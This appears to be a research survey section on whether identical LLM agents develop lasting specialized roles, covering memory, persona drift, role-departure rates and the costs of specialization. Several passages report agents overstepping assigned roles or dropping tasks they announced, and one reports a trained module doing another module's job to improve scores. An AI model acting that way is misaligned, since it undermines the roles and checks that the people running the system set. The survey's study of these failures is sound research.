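Nobody appears to have estimated $g$ for language-model agents, and a log of their actions wouldn't be enough to estimate it. Suppose agents learn nothing from their past, but each has a fixed probability $p$ of choosing task 1, and all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally common. Agents that choose task 1 three times out of three mostly have a high $p$, so many of them choose it again. The share that does is the average of $p^4$ divided by the average of $p^3$, or (1/5)/(1/4) = 0.80. Reinforced choice with $g = 1$ also gives 0.80, and the two models agree on the probability of every possible sequence of choices, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether agents repeat a task out of habit or because of a fixed preference.

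The same ambiguity affects a result from Alisch and colleagues, whose 50 agents formed lasting relationships. The longer two agents had been in continuous contact, the more likely they were to stay in contact for another hour, with the probability reaching about 90 percent after seven hours. Contact may have made further contact more likely, but pairs that suited each other from the start would also have stayed in contact longer.

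Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours formed lasting relationships 1.24 times as often as pairs in general. Similar personality scores made no detectable difference, so first contact might matter more than fixed character. However, these early emotions didn't improve predictions once the researchers accounted for how much a pair talked.

### What the other agents remember

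Records that other agents keep can also hold an agent in its role. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents answer 80 questions. Every agent received one passage per question, and the same two agents always got the useful passages, but nobody told the team. The agents then revised their answers three times, each time after reading one agent's answer. A small learning program chose whose answer each agent read, based on how well earlier choices had turned out.

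After 40 questions, the researchers either kept the program's records, erased them or shuffled them among the agents. Compared with erasing the records, keeping them increased how often agents consulted other well-informed agents by 4.9 percentage points for a Qwen model and 4.1 for a Gemma model. Choices also became more concentrated on a few agents, but the researchers detected no gain in the accuracy of the final answers.

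Agents can also regain expectations that were erased. Gemma agents with saved records chose a well-informed agent 9.6 points more often than those without during the first 20 questions, but only 2.2 points more often during the next 20. With the Qwen model, the difference didn't shrink.

In this experiment, the researchers decided which agents were well informed, and the records were statistics rather than notes that a language model reads. The experiment shows how a record can keep other agents coming back to an agent, but not how that agent first gets its role.

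### OpenLife: agents that rewrite their own identities

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent's prompt included files describing who it was and how it should act, which the agent could rewrite. Background programs suggested changes to the identity files based on patterns in the agent's memory. They revised the file on how to act only when a lesson recurred across several episodes. Repeated activities were therefore more likely than isolated ones to shape future prompts, which makes this kind of feedback loop strong.

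The text that agents produced on their own initiative became more distinct from agent to agent over time. The researchers converted this text into numerical vectors and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 0 if the agents' texts overlap heavily and near 1 if each agent's texts form a tight, separate cluster. The score rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. The score for group chat messages stayed near 0 because the agents all talked alike there.

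In *OpenLife*, sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami wrote essays and a blog while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Their base model can't explain that difference, but other factors could, such as their notes, their encounters or chance. It's hard to tell which, because they also had different names and sami started first. The paper describes only one run, so it's unknown whether uro would take up music again if it started over.

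At least one chance event doesn't seem to have fixed an agent's role. sami built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum asked for one, but sami remained mainly a writer. In mid-June sami made its first sale, a $5 book of its essays. It had already been writing for weeks by then, so income can't have started the habit.

Each agent was trying to keep itself running on a limited budget. Because the agents had no shared goal, these pursuits are not a division of labor in the usual sense.

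In late April, partway through the run, the researchers also changed the prompts to describe the agents as artificial life instead of personal assistants without goals of their own. They gave the agents a basic income from May 9 and kept adding new programs. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effect of the new prompt. The new prompt may have made the agents' differences more visible by encouraging self-directed work, but it doesn't explain why one agent wrote and another composed.

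### AgentNet: experience that attracts more work

In the AI systems described so far, agents mostly chose their own tasks. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, built a system in which an agent's experience determines which tasks reach it. Each agent stores the steps it took on earlier tasks and retrieves the most similar ones when it gets a new task. It also has a capability vector, a list of numbers describing what it is good at. After a task, the system updates the vector:

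$$c_{\text{new}} = \beta\, c_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta c$$

Here $\Delta c$ reflects the abilities the agent showed on the task, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old experience fades. The system sends each new task to the agent whose vector matches it best. That agent can complete the task, split it or forward it to another agent.

An agent that does well on a language task therefore becomes more likely to get the next one. Because the best match always gets the task, even a tiny lead can decide the assignment. In the model of reinforced choice, this rule would correspond to an infinite $g$. The agents started with equal capabilities and ran at temperature 0, so the first differences probably came from the order of the tasks and the way the program broke ties.

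After 627 training problems, the agents' ability scores for reasoning, language, knowledge and sequences were fairly even in teams of three and more uneven in teams of five, seven and nine. Yang and colleagues interpret this as clearer specialization in larger teams. But in a larger team each agent probably works on fewer problems, so its scores also vary more by chance. The scores would be more convincing evidence of specialization if the researchers had compared them with scores from randomly assigned tasks.

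Experience improved the teams' results. With three agents, accuracy on a set of reasoning problems was 86 percent after training and 76 percent without it. This gain doesn't show that specialization helped, because stored examples can help a generalist too, and teams of three were the least specialized. Increasing the team size from three to nine, with somewhat larger memories, raised accuracy during training only slightly, from 80.4 to 81.2 percent.

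A system like this can also keep a poor early assignment. An agent that the system doesn't choose at first gains no experience, so the system may never choose it later, even if it would have done the job better. Yang and colleagues describe exploration by the task-routing agents as an open problem.

### Could memory alone split identical agents?

AgentNet has both memory and a program that sends work to the most experienced agent. In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) proposes that memory alone could be enough. Copies of one small model with different memories would abruptly develop stable roles once the group was large enough and the pressure of the tasks was high enough. Ferreira also predicts that such a group would outperform any uniform group of the same size.

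None of the experiments in *Cognitive Cells* tests how memory and early chance events fix an agent's role, but one measured how much models' answers vary by chance. Ferreira had two models answer the same arithmetic questions repeatedly at temperature 0.7. The entropy of the answers was 1.27 bits for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.38 bits for one with 3 billion. If more capable models generally vary less, their copies will have fewer accidental differences for memory to build on.

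Ferreira suggests measuring roles by the entropy of their distribution across the group, so a test would also need a measure of persistence.

### What does a lock-in score of 0.97 mean?

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report numbers that seem to show agents settling into fixed jobs. In their simulation, CAREB-MAS, 18 agents produced three resources over 30 rounds. Each round, the agents discussed their plans, and then each divided its labor among the resources. Working on a resource increased an agent's skill at it.

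This can turn a chance event into a real advantage. Output per unit of labor is proportional to $\ln(1+s)$, where $s$ is skill. If an agent has a skill of 2 in every resource and spends one round entirely on the first, its skill there rises to 3. It then produces 26 percent more of that resource per unit of labor than of the others.

Ji and colleagues measured specialization with a "lock-in" score. It reached 0.972 when all groups had the same mix of skills and 0.985 when each group was strongest in a different resource. The scores rose early and then stayed flat, which they interpret as a stable division of labor.

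The paper defines the score in two ways. One appendix defines it as the cosine similarity between an agent's consumption preferences and its skills, and another as the similarity between its division of labor and its skills. Neither version measures how concentrated an agent's work is. Suppose three agents each start with a skill of 2 in all three resources and divide their labor in the same way for 30 rounds:

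| Division of labor | Labor-skill similarity at the start | After 30 rounds | Gini coefficient of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| All on one resource | 0.577 | 0.996 | 0.67 |

The pure generalist has a perfect score throughout, and the complete specialist ends with the lowest score of the three. Skill is mostly accumulated labor, so any agent with steady habits will score close to 1.

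The preference version has a different problem. Each agent's system prompt lists its consumption preferences, which the researchers drew at random. If agents work in proportion to these preferences, their skills come to match the preferences and the score approaches 1. Any differences in their work would then come from the prompt rather than from early accidents. Agents that matched their preferences perfectly would put an average of 61 percent of their labor into their main resource.

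The preference version also gives generalists a fairly high score. Agents with equal skills in all three resources would average about 0.83. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.833, so they may not have specialized at all.

The starting skills are also unclear. The paper gives them as ratios, 2:2:2 for every group in one condition and 4:1:1 for one of the families in the other. These could be each agent's skills, but they could also be the number of members skilled at each resource, since each group has six members and the program shuffles skills within groups. If they are numbers of members, the agents had different specialties from the start.

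Ji and colleagues also tested simpler agents without the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity. DeepSeek-V3 agents scored 0.979 without them and 0.971 with them. The researchers conclude that specialization comes largely from the language model itself, but the scores would look the same if the measure gave almost any steady agent a high score. GPT-4o-mini's figures match DeepSeek's to three decimals, as do several of its other results. This looks like a copying error, so the GPT-4o-mini figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

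The appendix does define a better measure, late labor concentration, which is the Gini coefficient of an agent's division of labor, averaged over the last fifth of the run. As the table shows, it would separate the generalist from the specialist, but Ji and colleagues don't report its values. They argue, correctly, that a concentration index would miss whether work is stable and matches skill, but they could have reported both kinds of measure.

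### Wiping, swapping and shortening memories

The best way to test whether memory keeps an agent in its role is to change the memory halfway through a run. Researchers have done this to study skills and behavior, but apparently not to study roles in a group with a shared goal.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents in a simulated world discovered they could make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Its scores on three other goals didn't change. The same method could remove everything an agent has written about farming without affecting the rest of its knowledge.

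*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied runs partway through and continued them with intact, blank or exchanged memories. Blank memories lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points. In an experiment on roles, an agent might therefore leave a job after a memory swap simply because the swap made it worse at that job. Swapping the memories of two farmers would be a useful control. If both keep farming, but a farmer and a guard switch jobs after swapping memories, then the switch is due to the job information in the notes.

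Alisch and colleagues found that agents took on much of each other's behavior when they exchanged memories, and their method would also suit a study of jobs. They saved each agent's complete state at set times and tested copies outside the running world, so the tests didn't affect the original run. Researchers could copy a whole village in the same way once its roles had settled, then change one thing in each copy:

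| Change | If the agent's own notes hold the role | If other agents or the surroundings hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the farmer's memory | It may choose a new job | It returns to farming |
| Swap the farmer's and guard's memories | They trade jobs | They keep their jobs |
| Keep only the farmer's latest notes | It changes jobs more often | It changes jobs no more often |
| Wipe everyone else's notes about the farmer | It keeps farming | It may change jobs |

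The last change would separate the farmer's own habits from other agents' expectations. Researchers would also have to reset the farmer's tools and location, because an agent with no memory that starts next to a planted field with a hoe in its inventory will probably farm. They should look at its first few choices after the wipe, since the other agents could soon teach it its old job.

Researchers could test whether an early accident is enough to create a role by assigning each agent's first three tasks at random, then letting it choose. If agents only have fixed preferences, those three tasks won't affect their later choices. If choices reinforce themselves, agents will tend to stay with the task they were assigned, and how often they do so would provide an estimate of $g$.

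## Do agents do the jobs they claim?

An agent can have "I am the village farmer" in its notes and still spend most of its time mining. It may also announce a job and then not do it. In the AI Village, GPT-4.1 took on tasks and dropped them. Several agents may do the same work under different titles, which is a risk when agents invent role names freely, as Dochkina's did. Other agents specialize without naming their specialty. For example, a villager that calls itself a helper may be the only one that repairs the fences.

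### Predicting the next action

One way to test an agent's title is to check how well it predicts the agent's next action. The test compares predictions based on the title alone, on the agent's own past actions alone, and on the most common action in the whole group. If the title predicts better than the group's most common action, it is informative about the agent's work. If the agent's past actions predict better than the group's most common action, the agent has an enacted role, whether or not its title fits.

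Suppose four agents call themselves Farmer, Miner, Builder and Guard, and divide 20 actions each as follows:

| | Farming | Mining | Building | Guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Miner | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Builder | 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Guard | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If each agent's next 20 actions follow the same pattern, guessing from the titles would be right 14 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 26 times out of 80, or 32.5 percent. Guessing each agent's own most common past action, which is farming for all four, would be right 50 times, or 62.5 percent. But farming is also the group's most common action, so the individual histories don't improve the guess. The titles have a role entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four agents. The mutual information between agent and action is 0.03 bits, less than chance would produce on average in a log this short.

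The test gives different results if each agent really concentrates on one task, spending 17 of its 20 actions there and one on each of the others:

| Village | Guess from title | Guess from own past | Guess from group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different titles, nearly the same work | 32.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Each agent does the job in its title | 85% | 85% | 25% |
| Each agent does the job in another's title | 5% | 85% | 25% |
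| Distinct work, all called "villager" | 25% | 85% | 25% |

The guesses based on titles have to come from outside the log. If a program learns from the log what "Miner" means, and only one agent has that title, the title is just another name for that agent and predicts as well as its history. People could make the guesses, or the program could learn from other runs in which different agents had the same titles. The titles also have to predate the actions, because a title chosen after a day of mining may only describe that day. Some tasks take many actions in a row, so it's better to predict which task an agent starts next than to predict its next action.

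No published study of unassigned roles appears to have run this test. The closest relative is a score for assigned roles. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, compare the text of each agent's behavior with the role descriptions of all $n$ agents. They calculate the cosine similarities and convert each agent's row into shares that add up to 1, giving a table $P$. If every agent fits only its own description, $P$ is the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is

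$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert P - I \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect team scores 1. If every agent fits all the descriptions equally well, the score is $1/(1+\sqrt{n-1})$, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.33 for five, so teams of different sizes aren't comparable. The score also depends on text. An agent that keeps writing about testing will resemble the tester's description even if it never runs a test.

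### Titles, tools and procedures

A job title might still help an agent do the job well. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour distinguish a role as an identity, such as "data scientist", from a role as a capability, such as a tool or a procedure. They had a single GPT-4o-mini agent write programs that made predictions from five datasets. The agent had either no title or the title Data Scientist, Researcher, Data Analyst or Engineer. The researchers tested each option alone, with a plan the agent wrote, with an expert's instructions on method, and with a tool that described the dataset, including its column types and missing values.

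Four of the datasets involved sorting items into categories. The ranges below cover the agent without a title and with each of the four, and the scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100 here:

| Dataset | Title or none, nothing else | With expert procedure | With dataset tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 64.3–67.0 | 62.0–78.6 |
| EU-IT | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8–40.3 | 18.7–32.7 |
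| Yelp | 41.9 | 96.0–100 | 38.9–41.0 |
| Volkert | 65.0–65.8 | 94.5–95.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

Titles alone and the agent's own plans made almost no difference. The expert procedure helped on all four datasets, although only slightly on EU-IT. The tool helped on WiFi, made little difference on Yelp and Volkert, and lowered scores on EU-IT. According to the researchers, the tool helps an agent that doesn't know the data, but not one that lacks a method. The perfect scores on Yelp are a little suspicious and could mean that one of the 184 columns reveals the answer.

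The researchers say the tool raised the WiFi score from 37.3 to 78.6, but the agent that scored 78.6 was also called Researcher. Without a title, the score rose to 62.0. On EU-IT, the agent called Engineer had the lowest score, 18.7, while the agent without a title scored 25.6. Titles might therefore matter once an agent has a tool, but the researchers ran each configuration only once, so these differences could easily be chance.

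This suggests that a group has more reason to send work to an agent that has been given a useful procedure than to one that has only been given a title. But the experiment measured how well agents did assigned tasks, not which tasks they would choose, so an agent called Data Analyst might still pick the analysis and leave the writing to others.

### How often do agents leave their assigned roles?

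Most evidence on agents departing from their roles comes from teams whose designers assigned those roles. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. In one type, "disobey role specification", an agent violates the responsibilities or limits of its role and may behave like another agent. This type accounted for only 1.5 percent of failures. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions were much more common, at 13.2 percent. A language model labeled the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.77).

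Newer counts are far higher. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write software for 1,200 tasks and used a language model to judge whether any agent did work that belonged to another role, such as a reviewer rewriting the code. This happened in 42.7 percent of tasks with a small Qwen model in ChatDev, a system modeled on a software company, and in 25.3 percent with a small Llama model in MetaGPT, a similar system. The rate was lower with larger models, but it was still 35.8 percent with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

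These figures measure different things. Cemri and colleagues report a share of all failures, while Yang and colleagues report the share of tasks with at least one departure. Kim and colleagues counted turns and found that agents broke their roles in about 6 percent of them. If every turn has a 6 percent chance of a departure, a task with nine turns has a 43 percent chance of at least one. Agents can therefore have a high rate per task even if they mostly do their own jobs.

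It's harder to tell how much these departures matter. In ChatDev, tasks with overstepping scored about 21 percent lower on quality and took 86 percent longer, but difficult tasks could cause both the overstepping and the poor results. Zhou and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to keep to its roles, which cut the overstepping rate from 46.4 to 8.4 percent. If overstepping caused the whole difference in quality, average quality should have risen by about 9 percent, but it rose by 2 percent. With a Llama model, it rose by almost 10 percent. Yang and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activity whenever a detector found signs of overstepping, and quality rose by 10 to 11 percent. So overstepping probably does some harm, but how much depends on the model and the method.

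Kim and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the roles helps. In one version of their software team, only the prompt told the planner, executor and checker what to do. In another, file permissions stopped them from doing each other's work. Enforcement reduced the checkers' attempts to edit code from 256 to 72, but cases of the executor making its own plans rose from 261 to 416. Executors may have planned more because enforcement also hid the agents' message histories from each other. Agents broke their roles in about the same share of turns, 6.4 percent without enforcement and 6.2 percent with it. The teams solved 42.7 and 40.5 percent of their tasks, a difference that could be chance, so the success rate could not be used to tell which agent had done what.

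*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that learned from its results. One module was supposed to break a question into smaller ones, and a second was supposed to answer them. As training improved the final answers, the first module increasingly put the correct answer into its sub-questions, doing the second module's job. The researchers noticed this because they measured what the first module wrote.

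### Do personas fade?

An agent may also start in its role and drift out of it. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a LLaMA model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the likely causes. The persona stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it influences each new response less. Training that rewards agreeable answers may add to the effect.

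Agents also pick up each other's roles. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents, most of them about transactions. Agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Reasoning models still did so in 32.8 percent of conversations. The problem arose in longer conversations, after an agent had taken seven or more turns. Requiring structured responses reduced it to 9 percent.

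Both kinds of drift could erode a division of labor, because agents become more alike when they return to the same default or copy their partners. This may be worse when agents are working toward a goal, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas faded more in goal-directed conversations than in conversations about the persona itself.

The evidence on coding is mixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' default assistant persona over conversations of up to 15 turns and found only slight drift during coding and writing, but a lot during discussions of therapy and philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions, including one of 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some of its 23 models. Some models drifted almost immediately, and one hardly drifted. Summarizing the session to save space didn't reliably restore the original persona.

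Session length may explain part of the difference. But the drift in *ContextEcho* mainly affected models' tone and how they described themselves, and an agent that no longer sounds like a farmer can still farm. Repeating the prediction test for each part of a run would show whether an agent also drifts out of its job. If it does, its title should predict its actions less accurately as the run goes on, which a change of tone alone should not cause.

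### Why an agent's statements can overstate its role

In *Project Sid*, only the action profiles used evidence other than the agents' stated goals. Roles inferred from such goals can make a group look more specialized than it is, because agents may never act on the goals and because a single label hides mixed work. The Guard in the example above spends only a fifth of its actions on guarding, but it would look like a full-time guard if it mostly talked about guarding.

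A visible title can also sway the model that assigns the labels. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when three language models judged whether 285 pieces of work were successful. The judges agreed well (kappa of 0.74) when they could see the result of an automatic test, but kappa fell to 0.07 when the researchers hid that result.

A log of actions can correct for this if it records which agent did what, when, for how long and whether it worked. It should also include the prompt and title the agent had at the time, with its messages stored separately. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) points out that a record of an action can be inadequate if it leaves out the circumstances and who authorized the action. Those details would help distinguish a miner that has taken up farming from one that helped with a single harvest because the farmer asked.

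Researchers could then infer each agent's role twice, once from its statements and once from its actions with names and titles removed, allowing "mixed" as an answer. For the four agents in the example, the statements could easily give four different roles and an entropy of 2 bits. Classifying them by their most frequent actions would make all four farmers, with an entropy of 0.

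## Why would agents with identical, fixed weights gain from specializing?

An agent can do exactly what its role describes without making its group any better off. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gives the usual explanation of why specialization helps. Workers who repeat one task get better at it, lose no time moving between tasks, and are more likely to invent tools for the work. In Smith's pin factory, ten workers dividing the work into steps could together make 48,000 pins a day.

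Most of the usual reasons to specialize seem not to apply to agents with frozen weights. Practice doesn't improve the model, and a new prompt switches an agent from farming to mining immediately. Agents can write useful scripts, but they can copy them to each other in seconds, so a group doesn't need a specialist to benefit.

### The case for changing jobs freely

Dochkina argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that a language model loses nothing by switching roles, so fixed roles impose a human limitation on it.

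*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one agent can play every part in a team that shares a base model. At each step, a program gives the model the prompt for the current role and the conversation so far. The model's possible replies have the same probabilities as those of a separate agent with that prompt, so any given transcript is equally likely either way. One agent can also take less computation, because it can reuse its stored processing of the conversation (the KV cache) when the role changes.

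In tests with GPT-4o mini, a single agent mostly matched the teams it replaced. With one team design, the estimated cost on a question-answering benchmark fell from $1.44 to $0.53, although the score also fell, from 72.1 to 68.4. But the proof covers only teams whose members all read the same history, and specialists might do better because they can read different ones. The proof also doesn't account for the time a single agent takes to play its roles one after another.

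Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, add an argument about lost information. If $C$ is everything a single agent can read, $M$ the messages that specialists write from it and $Y$ the correct answer, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

The messages agents exchange can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8 percent accuracy, and teams with assigned roles such as fact extractor and skeptic averaged 38.1 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6 percent for single agents and 42.3 percent for teams.

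### How much each agent has to read

Changing jobs costs the weights nothing, but the agent may have to read a lot before it can do the new job. Suppose a project has four jobs, each with 40,000 tokens of background material:

| Arrangement | Each agent reads | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four generalists, each prepared for every job | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| Four agents that rotate through the jobs and drop the old material each time | 160,000 over four rounds | 640,000 |
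| Four specialists | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| One agent that does all four jobs | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The specialists read 75 percent less than the four generalists did, but no less than the single agent did. Specialization therefore saves reading only if the group has some other reason to use four agents, such as finishing sooner.

Caching reduces the saving. *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) explains that agents can share the stored processing of common prompts and documents. If reusing that processing costs a tenth as much as processing the text from scratch, the four generalists cost the equivalent of 208,000 tokens, and specialization saves only 23 percent.

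Caching also gives agents a reason to keep the same job, because a system can reuse a prompt only up to the first change. If an agent replaces farming notes near the start with mining notes, the system has to reprocess everything after them. In one *EfficientAgent* (2026) test, methods that rewrote early history cut the cache's hit rate from 96.5 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. Adding the mining notes at the end avoids this but leaves the farming notes in the agent's context.

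### Interference in a crowded context

Unneeded material could also make an agent worse at its job. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested how well an agent picks the right skill from a library. Accuracy held steady up to a critical library size and then dropped sharply, partly because the agent confused similar skills. A specialist needs fewer skills, so its library should be less likely to reach that size.

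Ordinary clutter seems to do less harm. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the question, the single agent's lead over a team shrank but didn't disappear. The team clearly won only when the researchers masked 70 percent of the context or replaced that much with random tokens, and few generalists will have to work with context that degraded.

Agents may also gain from specializing because they have fewer other agents to keep track of. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated simple optimizing programs rather than language models. A "specialist" could interpret few of the other programs' choices, and a "generalist" many. When programs could search widely at every step, complete specialists did 6.7 percent better than complete generalists, because each additional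 program they had to consider complicated their search. When programs could make only tiny adjustments, generalists did 7.3 percent better, because information about the others helped them find the right direction.

### Duplicated work, ownership and notes

Agents with different jobs are less likely to repeat each other's work. In *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025), accuracy rose from 32.5 to 53.5 percent when teams with distinct assigned roles grew from two agents to five. When every agent had the role of mathematical expert, accuracy fell from 34.5 to 31.5 percent. This result may not generalize, since the mathematics teams in *Beyond Division of Labor* did about as well on their first answers without roles as with them.

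Some resources also work better with one owner. An agent that has the password to a social media account and knows what it has already posted can keep running the account more easily than a newcomer could take it over. Cursor's rule against giving two planners the same decision follows the same logic.

Accumulated notes and scripts are the closest equivalent to practice. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) compared agents that started from scratch with agents that could reuse procedures from earlier runs. Reuse cut the tokens per task by 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. But any agent that can open the files gets the same benefit. A specialist therefore gains an advantage from experience only if its notes are private, as they were in the AI Village, or if the shared library has grown too large to search reliably.

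### What specialization costs

Every handover takes work, and on a short task it can take more than the task itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 configurations, matching the total number of steps. On a Minecraft crafting test, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team with a coordinator split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than single agents. On financial research, where agents could look into different questions at the same time, the best kind of team did 81 percent better than a single agent.

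Specialists can also make errors that nobody else can catch, because nobody else has read the same material. In the same study, errors grew by an estimated factor of 17.2 in teams whose members never saw each other's work, compared with 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. These estimates come from the agents' logs and overstate the practical effect. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

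A specialist may have nothing to do when its job isn't needed. About 45 percent of agents were idle in Dochkina's largest groups, which had 256 agents. Dochkina treats this idleness as a way of saving money, but also reports that increasing the group from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6 without improving quality. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

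Finally, a group of specialists is fragile. If four agents each have a 5 percent chance of failing and none can do another's job, all four jobs get done only 81 percent of the time. Agents that can take over any job avoid this. When Dochkina removed agents from groups of 32, or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents, quality recovered within one iteration.

### Bottlenecks in Overcooked

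Mieczkowski and colleagues studied a reason to divide work that doesn't depend on practice or reading. Agents that all do the same job may have to wait for shared equipment. For example, two cooks can work as generalists, each making soup from start to finish, or they can specialize, with one fetching ingredients while the other serves. In a kitchen with enough space and equipment, two generalists make soup twice as fast as one. If there is only one pot, the second generalist has to wait for it and would be more useful fetching a bowl.

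The researchers started from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction $f$ of a job can run in parallel, and that part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

They extended this to a job with $m$ subtasks:

$$S(N,B) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(i)/s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\min(N,B_i)}{\min(N-1,B_i)}$$

Here $f(i)$ is subtask $i$'s share of the total time, $N$ is the number of agents and $B_i$ is how many of them can do the subtask at once. For two agents, $s_i$ is 2 if both can work on the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. $B_i$ depends on the number of workstations and on how congested the route is. The paper doesn't fully explain how it converts a congestion score into a number of agents, but in Overcooked it treats scores of 0.8 or more as constrained.

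Suppose cooking takes 40 percent of the time, and bringing the onion, fetching a bowl and serving take 20 percent each. With two pots and plenty of space, $S$ is 2. With one pot, $S$ is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2), or 1.43. If a narrow passage also keeps the agents from bringing onions at the same time, $S$ falls to 1.25. When $S$ is lower, a second generalist adds less, and the researchers expected agents to specialize more.

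In the first experiment, they trained pairs of small neural networks in 3,200 kitchens, which varied in layout, workstations and recipe. They trained each pair from five random starting points and analyzed the run that earned the highest reward. Specialization, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two agents' actions, averaged 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, and narrow passages increased it. The correlation between $S$ and specialization was −0.486. Using $S$ to classify pairs as specialists or generalists was right 74.2 percent of the time, while always guessing "specialist" would have been right 74.9 percent of the time.

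Agents also specialized more in larger kitchens, so the second experiment kept every kitchen at five by five squares. The researchers used six layouts with one or two pots, three recipes and four arrangements of the workstations. Specialization averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The correlation with $S$ strengthened to −0.667, so $S$ accounted for about 44 percent of the variation.

Classification accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, but probably on very few cases. The reported statistics fit a test set of 11 kitchens, of which the classifier got 10 right and always guessing "specialist" would have gotten 7. With 10 out of 11, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59 percent to nearly 100 percent.

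### Would frozen agents respond in the same way?

These agents learned over ten million time steps, and the training itself seems to have made them specialize more. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchens without changing the best strategy, which for three-onion soup was for both agents to be generalists. When the area agents could explore also grew, average specialization rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The researchers suggest that a narrow job is easier to learn. Agents with frozen weights don't learn in this way, so they may specialize less than the trained agents did.

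The bottleneck would still give these agents a reason to divide the work despite Dochkina's argument, because the formula already assumes that agents lose nothing by changing subtasks. However, a single pot only gives agents a reason to do different things at the same moment. Two cooks could swap jobs after every soup and lose little more than the time spent walking across the kitchen. Lasting roles need a further reason, such as long distances or private notes.

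The study therefore predicts that agents with frozen weights will divide their work more when there is one pot than when there are two. No published study appears to have tested this with language models. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), however, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues measured how much faster teams of them work than a single agent. They gave up to five copies of one model 20 programming subtasks that depended on each other to varying degrees. By Amdahl's law, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, and 1.2 times as fast when only 20 percent can. Teams with preassigned tasks gained most when the work was most parallel, and their gains stayed roughly within the law's limits.

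Teams that chose their own tasks had a median speed 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with preassigned tasks. Their agents overwrote each other's files, and their median number of failed tests was 19 instead of 4. Choosing freely did let faster agents pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached. These agents chose individual tasks rather than lasting specialties, but if agents chose their own specialties, the gains from specializing would have to outweigh similar losses.

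### Specialists and generalists at equal cost

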